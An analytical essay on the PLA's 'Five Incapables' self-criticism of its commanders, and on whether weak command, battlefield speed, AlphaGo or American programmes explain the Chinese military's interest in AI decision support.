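# The Chinese Military's "Five Incapables" and Its Interest in AI Decision Support

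## What the Five Incapables are and how the PLA criticises itself

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the military of the Chinese Communist Party. Its roughly two million members serve the Party, not the Chinese state, and answer to the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping has chaired since 2012. The commission's official newspaper, PLA Daily, began publication on 1 January 1956. The paper does not claim to be independent. When Xi visited its offices in December 2015, he told the staff to hold to the principle that the paper belongs to the Party, as Cao, Luan and Li (2015) reported in *坚持军报姓党坚持强军为本坚持创新为要*. PLA units study its articles in compulsory political classes, so the paper is a good open record of what the PLA tells its own troops.

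Since 2015, some of the PLA's criticism of its own officers has been harsh. The phrase 五个不会, usually translated as the Five Incapables and sometimes as the "five cannots" or "five unables", refers to five things that some PLA commanders cannot do: judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, reach an operational decision, deploy their troops, and handle the unexpected. The analyst Elsa Kania argued in 2017 that weaknesses of this kind are one reason artificial intelligence appeals to the PLA as an aid to command.

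An invented example shows how the five differ. A brigade commander has orders to seize a bridge by dawn so that the rest of his group army, a corps-sized formation, can cross a river behind him. At three in the morning his drones find the bridge in ruins and enemy tanks moving along the near bank, and jamming has cut his link to headquarters. If he thinks the tanks are retreating when they are massing against his flank, he has misjudged the situation. If he pushes on to the ruins because the order names the bridge, he has missed his superiors' intent, which was to get the group army across the river. It could still cross at a ford eight kilometres upstream. If he understands all of this but keeps asking for one more report as dawn approaches, he has failed to make a decision. If he chooses the ford but puts his engineers at the tail of the column and leaves his artillery out of range of the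 far bank, he has made a sound decision but deployed his forces badly. If the ford turns out to be mined and the brigade stops because the plan doesn't cover mines, he has failed to deal with the unexpected.

The fullest account of the slogan in English comes from Dennis Blasko, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel and former attaché in Beijing. In *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities*, his testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Blasko (2019) called these tasks the fundamentals of combat leadership at every level of command. He also quoted the Chinese sentence behind the slogan, from a PLA Daily article of 13 October 2015. In that sentence, some commanders cannot do the five things 离开了机关, "once away from their staff", a condition that the English versions drop. The complaint is therefore at least partly about commanders' dependence on their staff, and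 the same officers might cope if a headquarters read the reports and drafted the plan for them.

### Where the slogan came from

The Five Incapables appeared in print before the October article. *The New PLA Joint Headquarters and Internal Assessments of PLA Capabilities* (Blasko, 2016) cites a text dated 5 February 2015 on the PLA's news site, China Military Online, that lists all five failings. By late August, a military newspaper's review of the exercise Joint Action 2015C was presenting training in the "Five Abilities" as the remedy.

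Writers in English sometimes credit Xi with the phrase. The Diplomat (2021), for example, refers to what Xi "termed" the Five Incapables. But the evidence that he coined it is thin. Blasko points to no dated speech in which Xi did so, and writes that such slogans probably emerge from staff work and consensus among senior leaders, after which military writers attribute them to the current chairman with formulas such as "Xi has incisively pointed out". The safest conclusion is that the PLA attributed the slogan to Xi and that he endorsed it. Xi did express concern about commanders in April 2016, when he visited the joint operations command centre and demanded "extraordinary measures" to train officers for joint command, meaning command of several services at once (Li and Li, 2016, *采取超常措施培养联合作战指挥人才*).

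The PLA has long condensed its self-assessments into numbered formulas, and the Five Incapables are one of several. Each formula is spelled out in full sentences at first and later appears only as a label, which an outsider can easily skip as boilerplate. The table lists the five formulas that Blasko discusses, with the number of PLA Daily articles in which each label appeared up to the end of 2018.

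| Slogan | In use from | The complaint | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Incompatibles (两个不相适应) | 2006 | The PLA is not modern enough to win a local war fought with information technology, nor capable enough for its assigned missions | 120 |
| Two Inabilities (两个能力不够) | 2013 (revived) | The PLA's ability to fight a modern war is insufficient, and so is its officers' ability to command one | 169 |
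| Two Big Gaps (两个差距很大) | 2013 | The PLA lags far behind China's security needs and far behind the leading militaries | 78 |
| Three Whethers (三个能不能) | 2014 | Can the PLA stay under the Party's absolute leadership, win when called upon, and find commanders fit to lead in war? | 27 |
| Five Incapables (五个不会) | 2015 | Some commanders cannot perform the five basic tasks of command | 163 |

*The "Two Incompatibles" and PLA Self-Assessments of Military Capability* (Blasko, 2013) traces the oldest of these, the Two Incompatibles, to a PLA Daily editorial of 1 January 2006. PLA writers credited it to Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, and it concerned the force as a whole. The Two Inabilities, which was attributed to Deng Xiaoping and revived under Xi, also covered the officers. Only the Five Incapables are solely about command.

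Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard professor, made the counts, and Blasko published them in the testimony and in a shorter article, *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019). They add up to 557. An article containing two of the slogans counts twice, so the number of separate articles is lower, but the total also leaves out articles that describe the failings without using the label. The annual rate is more informative than the total. The Five Incapables averaged about 41 articles a year over their first four years, compared with 28 a year for the Two Inabilities over six years.

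### Training as the cure

Much of that coverage accompanied training. In August 2016 the Army announced that its 17 Stride and Firepower exercises that year were meant to resolve the commanders' Five Incapables. The exercises send units across the country to fight on unfamiliar ground, and seven new rules were intended to make the fighting more realistic. Two years later all four services held courses for senior officers on the same theme. The Army's course lasted six and a half days and included the commanders and staffs of its five theatre-level headquarters and 13 group armies.

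PLA Daily's *聚焦陆军战役首长机关集训（上）* (2018) described one such test that summer. Fan Chengcai, commander of the Central Theatre's Army forces, had just taught a class by video link on handling sudden contingencies when the examiners gave him six of them. His staff sorted the information into charts, and Fan dealt with the most dangerous case first. The test took little more than ten minutes. The reporter praised his clarity and decisiveness, but a Party newspaper could hardly have criticised such a senior commander. Fan also had his staff with him throughout, so the 2015 complaint does not apply to his case.

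Similar testing continued in the 77th Group Army, which examined officers of regimental rank and above on improvising plans for high, cold terrain, and one of its leaders said that neither academic degrees nor crash courses would produce commanders (Peng and Ding, 2021, *砺兵高寒山地 精研作战指挥*).

### What the slogan proves

Blasko rejects the idea that the PLA advertises its incompetence to make rivals relax, and for good reasons. The assessments appear almost entirely in Chinese, in publications for soldiers and Party members, and are missing from the defence white papers, which Beijing writes for foreigners. They also match the problems any army has when it moves from the classroom to the field. The case for deception is that PLA Daily is online and Chinese leaders do sometimes plead weakness to foreigners. In 2011 the defence minister told his American counterpart that the PLA was two to three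 decades behind. But that was a vague remark about modernisation. Telling its own troops, year after year, that their commanders cannot read a battlefield would, as a deception, hurt the PLA itself.

Even when it is sincere, this criticism does not measure how common the problems are. The Chinese text refers to "some" commanders without specifying what share they make up, or their rank or service. Blasko infers from the constant repetition that "some" means "too many". This is plausible, but an order from above to campaign on the subject would produce the same repetition. The slogans also motivate troops and justify exercises, and Blasko suggests that the Two Incompatibles may have helped the PLA argue for bigger budgets. Once superiors began to reward the discovery of problems, some units staged discoveries, often of faults already found in earlier training. By early 2015 the PLA press was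 calling this a "problem show" (问题秀) and warning against it.

Reports about particular units are stronger evidence. A battalion commander with the newest Type 99A tanks lost an exercise in 2018 and explained that his unit had studied only what older tanks could do. Officers at the new Northern Theatre headquarters, picked from the best of the old regional command, described themselves as elementary students of joint operations. New combined-arms battalions mix troops from up to ten branches, and many of their commanders had no formal training in most of those branches. These commanders had also just received their own staffs, but many ignored them and tried to run a "one-man show". This is nearly the opposite of the 2015 complaint about officers lost without their staff. The PLA seems to have had both problems, at different levels of command, and a single slogan does not distinguish between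 them.

### Shared command and upward responsibility

The way the Party controls the army may partly explain why it produces commanders like this. A PLA unit has two leaders of equal standing, the commander and a political officer, who issue orders jointly. Both belong to the unit's Party committee, which sits above them and formally takes the unit's decisions by discussion and vote. Lee explains in *Building the Next Generation of Chinese Military Leaders* that when time is short, the person best placed to decide, in combat usually the commander, may act alone, but the committee shares responsibility for the decision and will probably review it afterwards.

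So the hypothetical brigade commander is allowed to choose the ford at three in the morning, but he has little incentive to. If he waits for instructions, others share the blame for the delay, but if he acts and loses a battalion, a committee will review his reasoning. One expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* argues that approvals and top-down control give commanders little reason to show initiative.

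PLA doctrine calls for mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and leaves the method to the subordinate. Wirth (2025) argues in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* that Xi's concentration of power and insistence on Party discipline also work against this, because responsibility shifts upward at every level of the hierarchy. In a 2024 thesis summarised in Air University's *The Human Dimension of the PLA*, US officer Brandon Amico took the "Five Incapables" slogan itself as a sign that the PLA does not trust its operational commanders to act independently. The leadership has shown some awareness of the problem. On 1 January 2019 the Central Military Commission issued guidance that distinguished deliberate violations from honest mistakes and suggested that officers who made mistakes while taking the initiative should not lose promotions.

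Fear of blame can explain why an officer will not decide or freezes when the plan fails, but it does little to explain why one misreads a map or puts artillery in the wrong place. Inexperience seems a more likely cause of those errors. The PLA has not fought a major campaign since its brief war with Vietnam in 1979. Lee adds that officers typically stayed in a single branch until about the rank of colonel and had almost no joint postings before 2016. Lee also says that, for at least a decade, most generals probably paid for their promotions.

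### The slogan since 2019

It is hard to establish whether PLA writers still use the phrase. Johnston's published counts stop at 2018. The PLA Daily commentaries that launched the 2018 and 2019 training years both used it, and Lee cites an article devoted to it on the PLA's website from 18 June 2019, but the dated Chinese examples end there. The phrase has lasted longer abroad. According to Blasko, the Pentagon's 2018 report to Congress mentioned a "five unable" problem in passing. Wirth still ranked the five as the most serious of the PLA's acknowledged failings in 2025, though in a passage about the debates that preceded Xi's reforms.

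The underlying weaknesses have persisted even though the label is out of date. In November 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published an assessment by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) in *Peace Disease*. The title is another PLA self-criticism, 和平病, for the slack habits of an army long at peace. Jones and colleagues judge that dual command could slow the PLA's response in wartime, limit initiative, and cause disagreement and confusion during combat. They also expect trouble with unplanned targets, a problem similar to the fifth incapable. Besides using the Chinese press, they interviewed military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly.

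Jones and colleagues set out to correct a literature that dwells on Chinese strengths, so their report focuses on weaknesses. They hedge their conclusions with "could" or "likely" and acknowledge that the PLA has improved in almost every area. Their diagnosis differs in an important way from the Five Incapables, which place the fault in individual officers, where training can fix it. When PLA Daily reported in December 2018 on why the related Two Inabilities persisted, it did relay structural reasons from Xi, including an unsound joint command system and lagging policy reform, but political officers were not among them. Jones and colleagues consider political officers one of the main problems. They also think the recent purges of senior commanders make matters worse, since it is unclear whether the Party is choosing the replacements for their skill or for their loyalty.

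## Kania's argument that AI appeals to an army with weak commanders

Elsa Kania was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, when it published her report *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Most of the report surveys what the PLA was writing about AI and what it was developing, from drone swarms to software for headquarters. The claim that AI could make up for weak personnel takes up a few sentences, on three pages of a 46-page text. Kania doesn't name this claim, but "the compensation argument" is a convenient label for it.

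Kania reads Chinese and worked from open sources: press reports, government plans, patents, technical papers, and articles by military and civilian scholars. She also spoke to PLA academics. These sources are good evidence of what Chinese officers and engineers think AI can do, but they seldom show why the leadership funds it. Kania acknowledges that the PLA had no formal AI strategy at the time and that its officers probably disagreed with one another, and she calls her own analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative".

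### How the argument runs

Kania suggests that the PLA could see AI as a way to compensate for a shortage of skill. The PLA was recruiting better-educated people but still lacked talent, its exercises were often scripted, and it had no recent experience of war. Software could do some of the work for which the PLA lacked capable people, and simulators could provide some of the missing practice. PLA researchers wanted to build an artificial "Blue Force", a computer-controlled enemy for officers to fight in war games, and the PLA was already funding research on virtual reality for training.

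Kania also suggests that PLA leaders who distrust their own people may come to regard AI as more reliable. PLA leaders tend to keep decisions at the top, and better communications have made this habit worse. A general who can see a distant unit on a screen can give it orders himself and bypass every headquarters in between, which the PLA calls skip-echelon command (越级指挥). Kania reads this as a possible symptom of distrust, and she sees other signs in the anti-corruption campaign and the constant reminders that "the Party commands the gun".

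The PLA also treats war as a science and hopes that data will make command more objective. In March 2017 Li Qiaoming, who commanded the ground forces of the Northern Theatre, wrote that big data would make command decisions "more scientific". Kania thinks this outlook, together with the preference for central control, could make the leadership rely on AI more than on human judgement. AI would then appeal to the leadership as a way around what she calls "persistent human and bureaucratic issues", although she adds that the same issues could hinder its adoption.

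Commanders' lack of skill and their superiors' lack of trust in them are different motives for adopting AI, and they call for different software. If the brigade commander at the ruined bridge is only inexperienced, he needs a decision-support program that travels with him, analyzes the drone pictures and suggests the ford. If his superiors distrust him, they will want tools that let the group army's headquarters watch the river and order the brigade to the ford directly. He then has no decision to make and learns nothing, yet the army must still depend on him once jamming cuts the link, as it did in the example.

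Distrust may also make leaders wary of AI. Kania points out that generals who won't delegate to a colonel may not want to delegate to an AI system either, and that a Party army has a particular reason to be cautious. In the summer of 2017, the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they appeared to criticise the Party as "corrupt and incompetent".

Kania has good evidence for the PLA's weaknesses. She cites a 2015 study of them by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and PLA Daily's own description of skip-echelon command. She has little evidence that these weaknesses explain the army's interest in AI. For the sentence about working around human and bureaucratic issues, she cites one Chinese article from July 2017. It is an odd source for a claim about commanders, because it proposes AI as a helper for small, scattered units, assisting with their missions, ideological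 work and even psychological counselling.

Kania cites a better source elsewhere in her report. In June 2017, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao asked in PLA Daily whether AI would replace commanders, and Kania cites them as expecting it to help offset "human physical and psychological shortcomings and defects". This is close to the compensation argument, but it refers to the shortcomings of people in general. Any commander gets tired and can take in only so much, so an officer in a very good army could have written the same thing.

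### The slogan in Kania's work

*Battlefield Singularity* does not use the phrase "Five Incapables" in its text or any of its 335 notes. PLA Daily had been using the phrase for two years by the time the report was published, and it would have been an obvious thing to cite. The report is therefore not evidence that the PLA regards AI as a cure for the Five Incapables. The connection between Kania's argument and the slogan is an inference from the overlap in the weaknesses they describe.

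The phrase is also missing from Kania's 2019 paper on nuclear command, *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*. She writes that concern over operational shortcomings could shape the PLA's approach to the technology, and that inadequate early warning and situational awareness "appear to be motivating" its use of AI. But these are mainly gaps in China's ability to detect an incoming attack, and they would exist however good its officers were. The paper also mentions a reported decision-support system for nuclear submarines that is meant to reduce the commanding officer's workload and mental burden, but a competent captain would welcome that help too. It refers readers to a chapter Kania published in December 2018 for a fuller discussion of AI in command.

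In *Command Confrontation*, Kania (2025) qualifies one of the premises. She still describes a PLA that favours unified, centralised command at the strategic level and for coordinating joint operations. But she adds that the PLA balances this by recognising that commanders must use their own initiative on a confusing battlefield, and that its theatre commands appear to be training for a mixture of the two. This weakens the part of the argument that rests on distrust, though perhaps not by much. One of her sources is a commentary urging the PLA to make full use of front-line commanders' initiative, and an army that already had plenty of initiative would have less need to publish such appeals. Wirth (2025) thought that Xi's insistence on discipline was still pushing responsibility upward.

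### Which software might help with which failing

The table covers the five failings one by one as an illustration, using the kinds of software Kania describes and the example of the bridge. Kania does not go through them individually.

| Failing | Software that might help | At the bridge | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the situation | Data fusion, which combines reports from many sensors into one picture | It tracks the tanks across several drone feeds and warns that they are massing | Good, while data keep arriving |
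| Understanding superiors' intent | At best, a program that compares the plan with the order | It notes that the order names the bridge | Poor |
| Reaching a decision | Plan generation and comparison | It sets out the likely cost of the bridge, the ford and waiting | Partial |
| Deploying troops | Planning and scheduling | It moves the engineers to the front and puts the guns within range | Good |
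| Handling the unexpected | Rapid replanning, and simulation beforehand | It proposes another crossing when the brigade finds mines | Good for foreseeable surprises |

AI decision support matches the commanders' weaknesses more closely if they fail mainly when they are away from their staff, as described in the 2015 wording. Much of a staff's work is collecting reports, drafting plans and checking timings. If software could do this work, the commander could take it with him.

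Deployment is the easiest case because so much of it is calculation, such as the range of the guns, the speed of the column, and the order in which vehicles reach the water. Decisions are harder because decision support can lay out three options with their risks, but a person still has to choose one. An officer who hesitates because he fears blame may treat the program's output as one more report to wait for. The output could also embolden him, because he can point to the recommendation if the Party committee later reviews his choice.

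Of the five incapables, understanding a superior's intent is the one AI is least suited to fix, because cameras and radar can't detect a general's purpose. Part of that purpose is in the order, part is in the plan of the formation above, and the general may never have written down the rest. The brigade commander who pushes on to the ruins is obeying the order as written, so a program that checked his plan against that order would approve the mistake. A modern language model could probably infer that the aim was to get the group army across the river if it had the group army's plan. But an army that keeps decisions at the top may be slow to share that plan with the brigade.

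NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, printed a count based on 370 PLA Daily articles from 2023, of which 132 referred to intelligentization, the PLA's word for building AI into its forces. Forty pointed to military decision-making as a use for AI, compared with 27 for unmanned weapons, 14 for "cognitive domain operations", which try to influence how people think, and 10 for situational awareness. The interest in decision-making fits the compensation argument, but a count of topics can't show why the writers chose them.

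Simulation differs from the other functions because it is meant to improve the commander before the battle. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research, a US think tank, describes using AI-enabled simulations to train forces that have never fought and to produce data for training an eventual "command brain", an AI system to support battlefield command. This comes closest to a practical programme for compensating for weak commanders, since the same games would teach the officers and help build the software meant to assist them. It is also a distant prospect. The obstacles the paper lists include a lack of trustworthy data, political risk and a shortage of talent, so the PLA would need some of the same people whose scarcity makes AI attractive.

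### Inexperience and the purges

More recent writers tend to emphasize combat experience, and they hedge less than Kania did. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, states that China has turned to AI as a substitute for direct combat experience, using war-gaming platforms, predictive models and algorithms that help plan operations. *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, claims that PLA writings often treat AI as a shortcut around missing experience and immature doctrine. That would be stronger evidence than anything in *Battlefield Singularity*, because it concerns what PLA authors write. But the PLA Daily article that the Takshashila paper gives as an example, on the use of ChatGPT in war, proposes the software for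 basic tasks that any army might give it, such as data analysis and decision support.

A newer version of the argument is based on the purges of senior officers. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, they were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six members Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remained. He had made his career in discipline inspection and had never commanded troops in the field.

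An article published by the Royal Australian Air Force concludes that China increasingly relies on AI to compensate for command structures weakened by the purges. This version is easier to test than Kania's because it ties the motive to dated events. If it is right, the PLA's demand for AI in command should have grown after the removals. But the purges cannot explain where the demand came from, because the Joint Staff Department was already calling for AI in operational command in August 2016, almost ten years before its chief was purged.

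The purges also suggest distrust more than a lack of skill. The ministry accused Zhang and Liu of serious violations of discipline and law, not incompetence. A leader who has removed most of his own high command may well want an army that depends less on the loyalty of individual officers, and AI could seem to offer one. This is speculation about Xi's thinking, and the PLA's published position is that AI should support commanders rather than replace them. As the Australian article notes, Chinese military publications consistently argue that responsibility and the final decision must stay with human commanders.

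### What the PLA is trying to buy

Unlike this commentary, procurement records show what PLA units were prepared to pay for. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published openly between 1 January 2023 and 31 December 2024. In these notices, a buyer describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. The study concentrates on AI for command, communications, computing and cyber operations, and for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and targeting.

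The researchers found the PLA seeking AI for every domain of warfare. Its requests included decision-support systems, tools to enhance sensors, and algorithms for data fusion. This is stronger evidence than Kania had in 2017, when she had to rely largely on statements of intent and research projects. The requests show that the PLA wants at least two of the kinds of software in the table, those for judging a situation and for reaching a decision. They don't show that a company delivered a working system or that commanders use it, and openly published notices are likely to leave out the most secret projects.

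The requests are much weaker evidence of motive. CSET interprets them as a sign that China wants to gather and combine more data so that the PLA can decide faster and operate more precisely. An army with excellent commanders would want that too. A buyer might request data fusion because it thinks its officers are poor judges of a battlefield, or because it thinks the battlefield now produces more information than anyone could absorb. A request for software to guide inexperienced commanders, or one that gave the Five Incapables as the reason for the purchase, would be better evidence for the compensation argument.

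## The rival explanation: the speed of war and the American example

Even an army with excellent commanders would have reasons to want AI in its headquarters, because combat may become too fast for any human staff to follow and a rival may already be building the software. PLA writers have given both reasons in print since at least 2016, with the United States as the rival. The idea that the PLA wants AI to compensate for weak commanders is mostly an inference by foreign analysts.

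### AlphaGo and the call for AI in command

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a strategy game from ancient China. Two of China's best-known players, Nie Weiping and Ke Jie, had predicted an easy win for Lee, according to the Chinese science journal 科技导报 (2016). The result prompted high-level seminars in the PLA. At one, participants discussed what the match meant for military command. They came from the National Defence University, the National University of Defence Technology and the Academy of Military Science, which advises the Central Military Commission directly. Kania cites a summary of the seminar that the journal China Military Science published on 2 April, less than three weeks after the last game.

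Officers understandably took Go as a model of command. A player looks over the whole board, gives up stones in one corner to gain ground in another, and makes moves whose value may show only much later. In their 2017 article, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. Lee was also one of the strongest players alive, so a machine that could beat him might make better decisions than even the best generals.

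The comparison with Go is flawed because both players see every stone, while a commander sees only a fraction of the enemy and guesses at the rest. 科技导报 pointed out in 2016 that AI had overtaken people only in a few fields with clear goals and rules. AI has since gone far beyond those fields, but commanders still have incomplete information about the enemy.

That August the Joint Staff Department took up the idea in Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal. It wrote that AlphaGo had shown the "tremendous potential" of AI in operational command, planning and decision support, and it wanted AI, big data and cloud computing in the PLA's joint command system. Its view carries more weight than an academic's essay because the department would use such a system itself. It presented the article as a study of Xi's remarks on his April visit to the joint operations command centre, where he had pressed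 for better-trained commanders. Concern about commanders was therefore part of the context, but the reasons Kania reports are AlphaGo and the new technology.

### Combat faster than thought

On 18 March 2016, three days after the last game, Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College predicted a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), the point at which combat moves too fast for the human mind to keep up. The word was in fashion at the time, but usually had a broader meaning, the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence in general.

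The reasoning behind this starts from the "OODA loop", a model by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd that PLA writers often use. Each side repeatedly observes what is happening, orients itself, decides and acts. The faster side acts while its enemy is still responding to a situation that no longer exists. If one army hands part of the loop to machines, its opponent has to do the same or fall behind, which leaves people on both sides less and less time. Eventually an officer who stays "in the loop" by approving every action may lose to one who is "on the loop", supervising machines and stepping in when something goes wrong. In *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), Kania wrote that keeping a human in the loop might at some point become a liability.

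Talent gives a commander little protection against this. Suppose the brigade commander at the ruined bridge is excellent. He sees at once that the tanks are massing and needs only four minutes to check the drone feeds and give his orders. An enemy whose software does the same work in twenty seconds can shell his column while he is still giving them.

In May 2021 PLA Daily gave figures for how much the loop had shortened. It took about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost simultaneously. These figures overstate the trend, because a drone that spots a vehicle and fires at it completes a very small loop, while an army still needs hours to plan a river crossing. They are a good argument for automating air defence or artillery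 fire, but a weaker one for giving a general an AI adviser.

The writer added that decisions based purely on commanders' experience now seemed 愚钝迟缓, roughly "slow-witted and sluggish". This was a complaint about relying on experience at all, which a veteran general would probably do more than a novice, so it differs from the Five Incapables even though it sounds similar. Chen and Zhou likewise expected AI to offset the "shortcomings and defects" of human beings in general.

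Iida Masafumi (2020), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, found a similar outlook in a survey of PLA writings, *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*. PLA writers expected AI and human commanders to make decisions together, each supplying what the other lacked. Unmanned systems would do most of the fighting at the front, while people withdrew to the rear to set strategy and command campaigns. This division of labour for a future war would apply to good commanders as much as to bad ones.

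### Deep Green and the fear of falling behind

PLA researchers also paid close attention to Deep Green, a project that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in the 2000s to help commanders plan and adapt during a battle. The commander would sketch his idea on a digital map, and the software would turn the sketch into a detailed plan. It would then simulate that plan and its alternatives against a range of enemy responses, producing a branching tree of possible futures and estimating the likelihood of each. Once the fighting began, the software would use reports from the field to rule out branches, simulate further ahead along those that remained, and warn the commander of a decision before he had to make it.

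With such a system, the brigade commander's staff would have simulated the loss of the bridge before the column set off. When drone images showed the bridge destroyed, the software would have moved the plan for that case to the top of its list, with the ford crossing and its likely drawbacks already worked out. At three in the morning, the commander would have had a short list of options instead of having to plan from scratch.

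DARPA wanted Deep Green to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle", a phrase Kania quotes. The US Army was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan at the time, so its officers had experience of war. If the Americans wanted Deep Green anyway, the PLA's interest in a similar system can be explained without pointing to weaknesses in its officers.

That interest is well documented. Major General Hu Xiaofeng, who runs war-gaming research at the National Defence University, studied AI as a visiting scholar at the University of California in the late 1980s. He gave a lecture analysing Deep Green in July 2016 and co-wrote a paper on intelligent command systems that December. Another academic at the National Defence University asked Kania about the project. Kania concluded that the PLA could pursue a comparable system, but she had no proof that it was building one.

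A fear of missing another military revolution lay behind this. The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology, and Kania writes that it feared a new "generational gap" with the United States and even a "technological surprise attack". She cites the summary of the AlphaGo seminar for the fear of a gap. PLA researchers were also following the Third Offset, the Pentagon's plan to renew its technological lead with AI and robotics. AlphaGo strengthened an interest that already existed. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defence University, had published a book on the "intelligentized" military revolution in the early 2000s, and wrote about its dawn in PLA Daily in January 2016, several weeks before the AlphaGo match.

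The gap still mattered to Beijing eight years later. *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024) described AI as a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the gap with the US military. The two researchers, from a Taiwanese defence institute, did not expect China to overcome its disadvantage in military AI soon, partly because of American restrictions on technology.

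### What Chinese developers built

Liu Zhong, an engineer at the National University of Defence Technology, began work in 2006 on what the Chinese press later called an "external brain" for commanders. His team looked for ways to add AI and automation to the PLA's existing command systems, so that officers could understand the battlefield and plan faster. By December 2015 they had finished a new system, and some units received it at least on trial. According to a profile on the news site Zhejiang Online (2016), the system had formally entered service after five years of work. The press praised it, but Kania found no detailed information on how much AI it contained or what it could do.

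According to the profile, Liu was inspired by US forces in the 1991 Gulf War, which combined command, control, communications and intelligence in one system while Chinese artillery officers still worked with slide rules and calculators. He wrote in his diary that he would devote himself to the weakest and most central link in producing combat power. He meant command, but the problem he had noticed was its poor tools. He wrote this more than twenty years before the Five Incapables appeared.

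In a more public test in September 2017, CASIA-Prophet 1.0, an AI system that played war games, beat the top human teams seven to one in the finals of a national contest at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College. The score is weak evidence of how the system would perform in war, where nobody fixes the rules in advance, and the best teams in a gaming contest are not necessarily good brigade commanders. PLA researchers wanted AI in war games to make the games more realistic, to study future combat and to train officers. The training purpose fits the compensation argument fairly well, since the PLA has turned to simulation partly because its officers have not fought. But experienced armies also like to train against strong opponents, and the match between human champions and a machine was partly inspired by AlphaGo.

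According to Casawi's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab*, the simulated commander that Jia Chenxing's team described in 2024 takes supreme command in computer war games involving all branches of the PLA, rather than advising anyone. It operates only in a laboratory at the same college. When something unexpected happens, it searches its memory for similar situations and quickly adapts what it finds into a workable plan, rather than looking for the best one. It learns from its victories and defeats. Jia's team gave it the adjustable character of a calm, seasoned strategist and limited its memory so that it forgets, as a person does.

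Jia's team built the system because the PLA tests its war plans in large simulations that need someone to make the top-level decisions, and senior commanders are few and seldom available. An army with brilliant generals would have the same problem, because they would still have too little time for simulations. The team also made the system forget, because they wanted a realistic stand-in for a commander. Engineers trying to make up for human weakness would be unlikely to build that weakness in. The team praised the system as efficient and easy to run repeatedly, and Casawi reports no contest in which it beat a human commander.

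### The argument in 2026

Researchers in this field have since begun using language models. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a model for command and control called C2-LLM. In one example, a user asks what steps a commander usually takes to reach a decision. The model's answer lists analysing the terrain and the enemy's tactics, strength and equipment, judging the situation, and drawing up a plan. The answer includes two of the Five Incapables, but only because they are standard steps of command that any staff college teaches. Listing them is no evidence that the software, or an officer using it, can carry them out. The team submitted the paper in November 2024, so it is also a poor guide to what PLA laboratories can do now.

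In August 2026 two articles in China Military Science drew attention abroad. In one, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data and display the battlefield in real time. Algorithms would produce the best plans and AI would automate decisions as events unfolded, so that the PLA could stay ahead of the enemy in awareness, command and psychological warfare. Automated decisions are hard to reconcile with PLA Daily's insistence on human command, which Lim (2026) examines in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. In the other article, researchers from Zhu's university and from Liu Zhong's more cautiously proposed that people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and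 develop plans.

By then US forces had moved beyond research and used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran. When a reporter asked about American use of AI there and in Venezuela, Jiang Bin (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, warned against giving AI too much influence over decisions in war. Four months later Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology. The two positions are compatible, since Jiang was objecting to unrestricted use. Together they suggest that Beijing disapproved of what the Americans had done but wanted to be able to do it too.

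Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026), of the Joint Operations College, set out the case in PLA Daily that October, in *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*. Their examples are all foreign. Ukraine's Marichka system compares the strength of the two sides, estimates losses and draws several possible plans on an interactive map. It has shortened planning in brigades and regiments, while commanders still choose the objective, the timing and the forces. NATO is running a nine-month test of a command platform from the American company Anduril, and Japan has hired Fujitsu to develop an "AI staff officer" by 2028. Li and Ji fault the older way of working, in which commanders rely on personal experience and staffs calculate by hand, because it overloads people once large amounts of data arrive from every domain. They conclude that an army must keep up with the trend. They do not single out Chinese officers, but such criticism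 would be unexpected in the paper's section on foreign militaries, where the article appeared.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

Ukraine's officers have more recent experience of large-scale war than almost anyone, and they still wanted Marichka, so an army with experienced commanders can also want AI in its headquarters. The foreign examples don't rule out the possibility that inexperience adds to the demand in an army whose commanders lack experience.

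The reasons that PLA writers give for wanting AI also deserve some weight. Embarrassment about the quality of its officers is a weak explanation for why the PLA's writers on AI prefer to discuss speed, data and the United States, because PLA Daily had criticised commanders openly for years. A better explanation may be that the engineers and theorists who write about AI are not the people who run the training campaigns.

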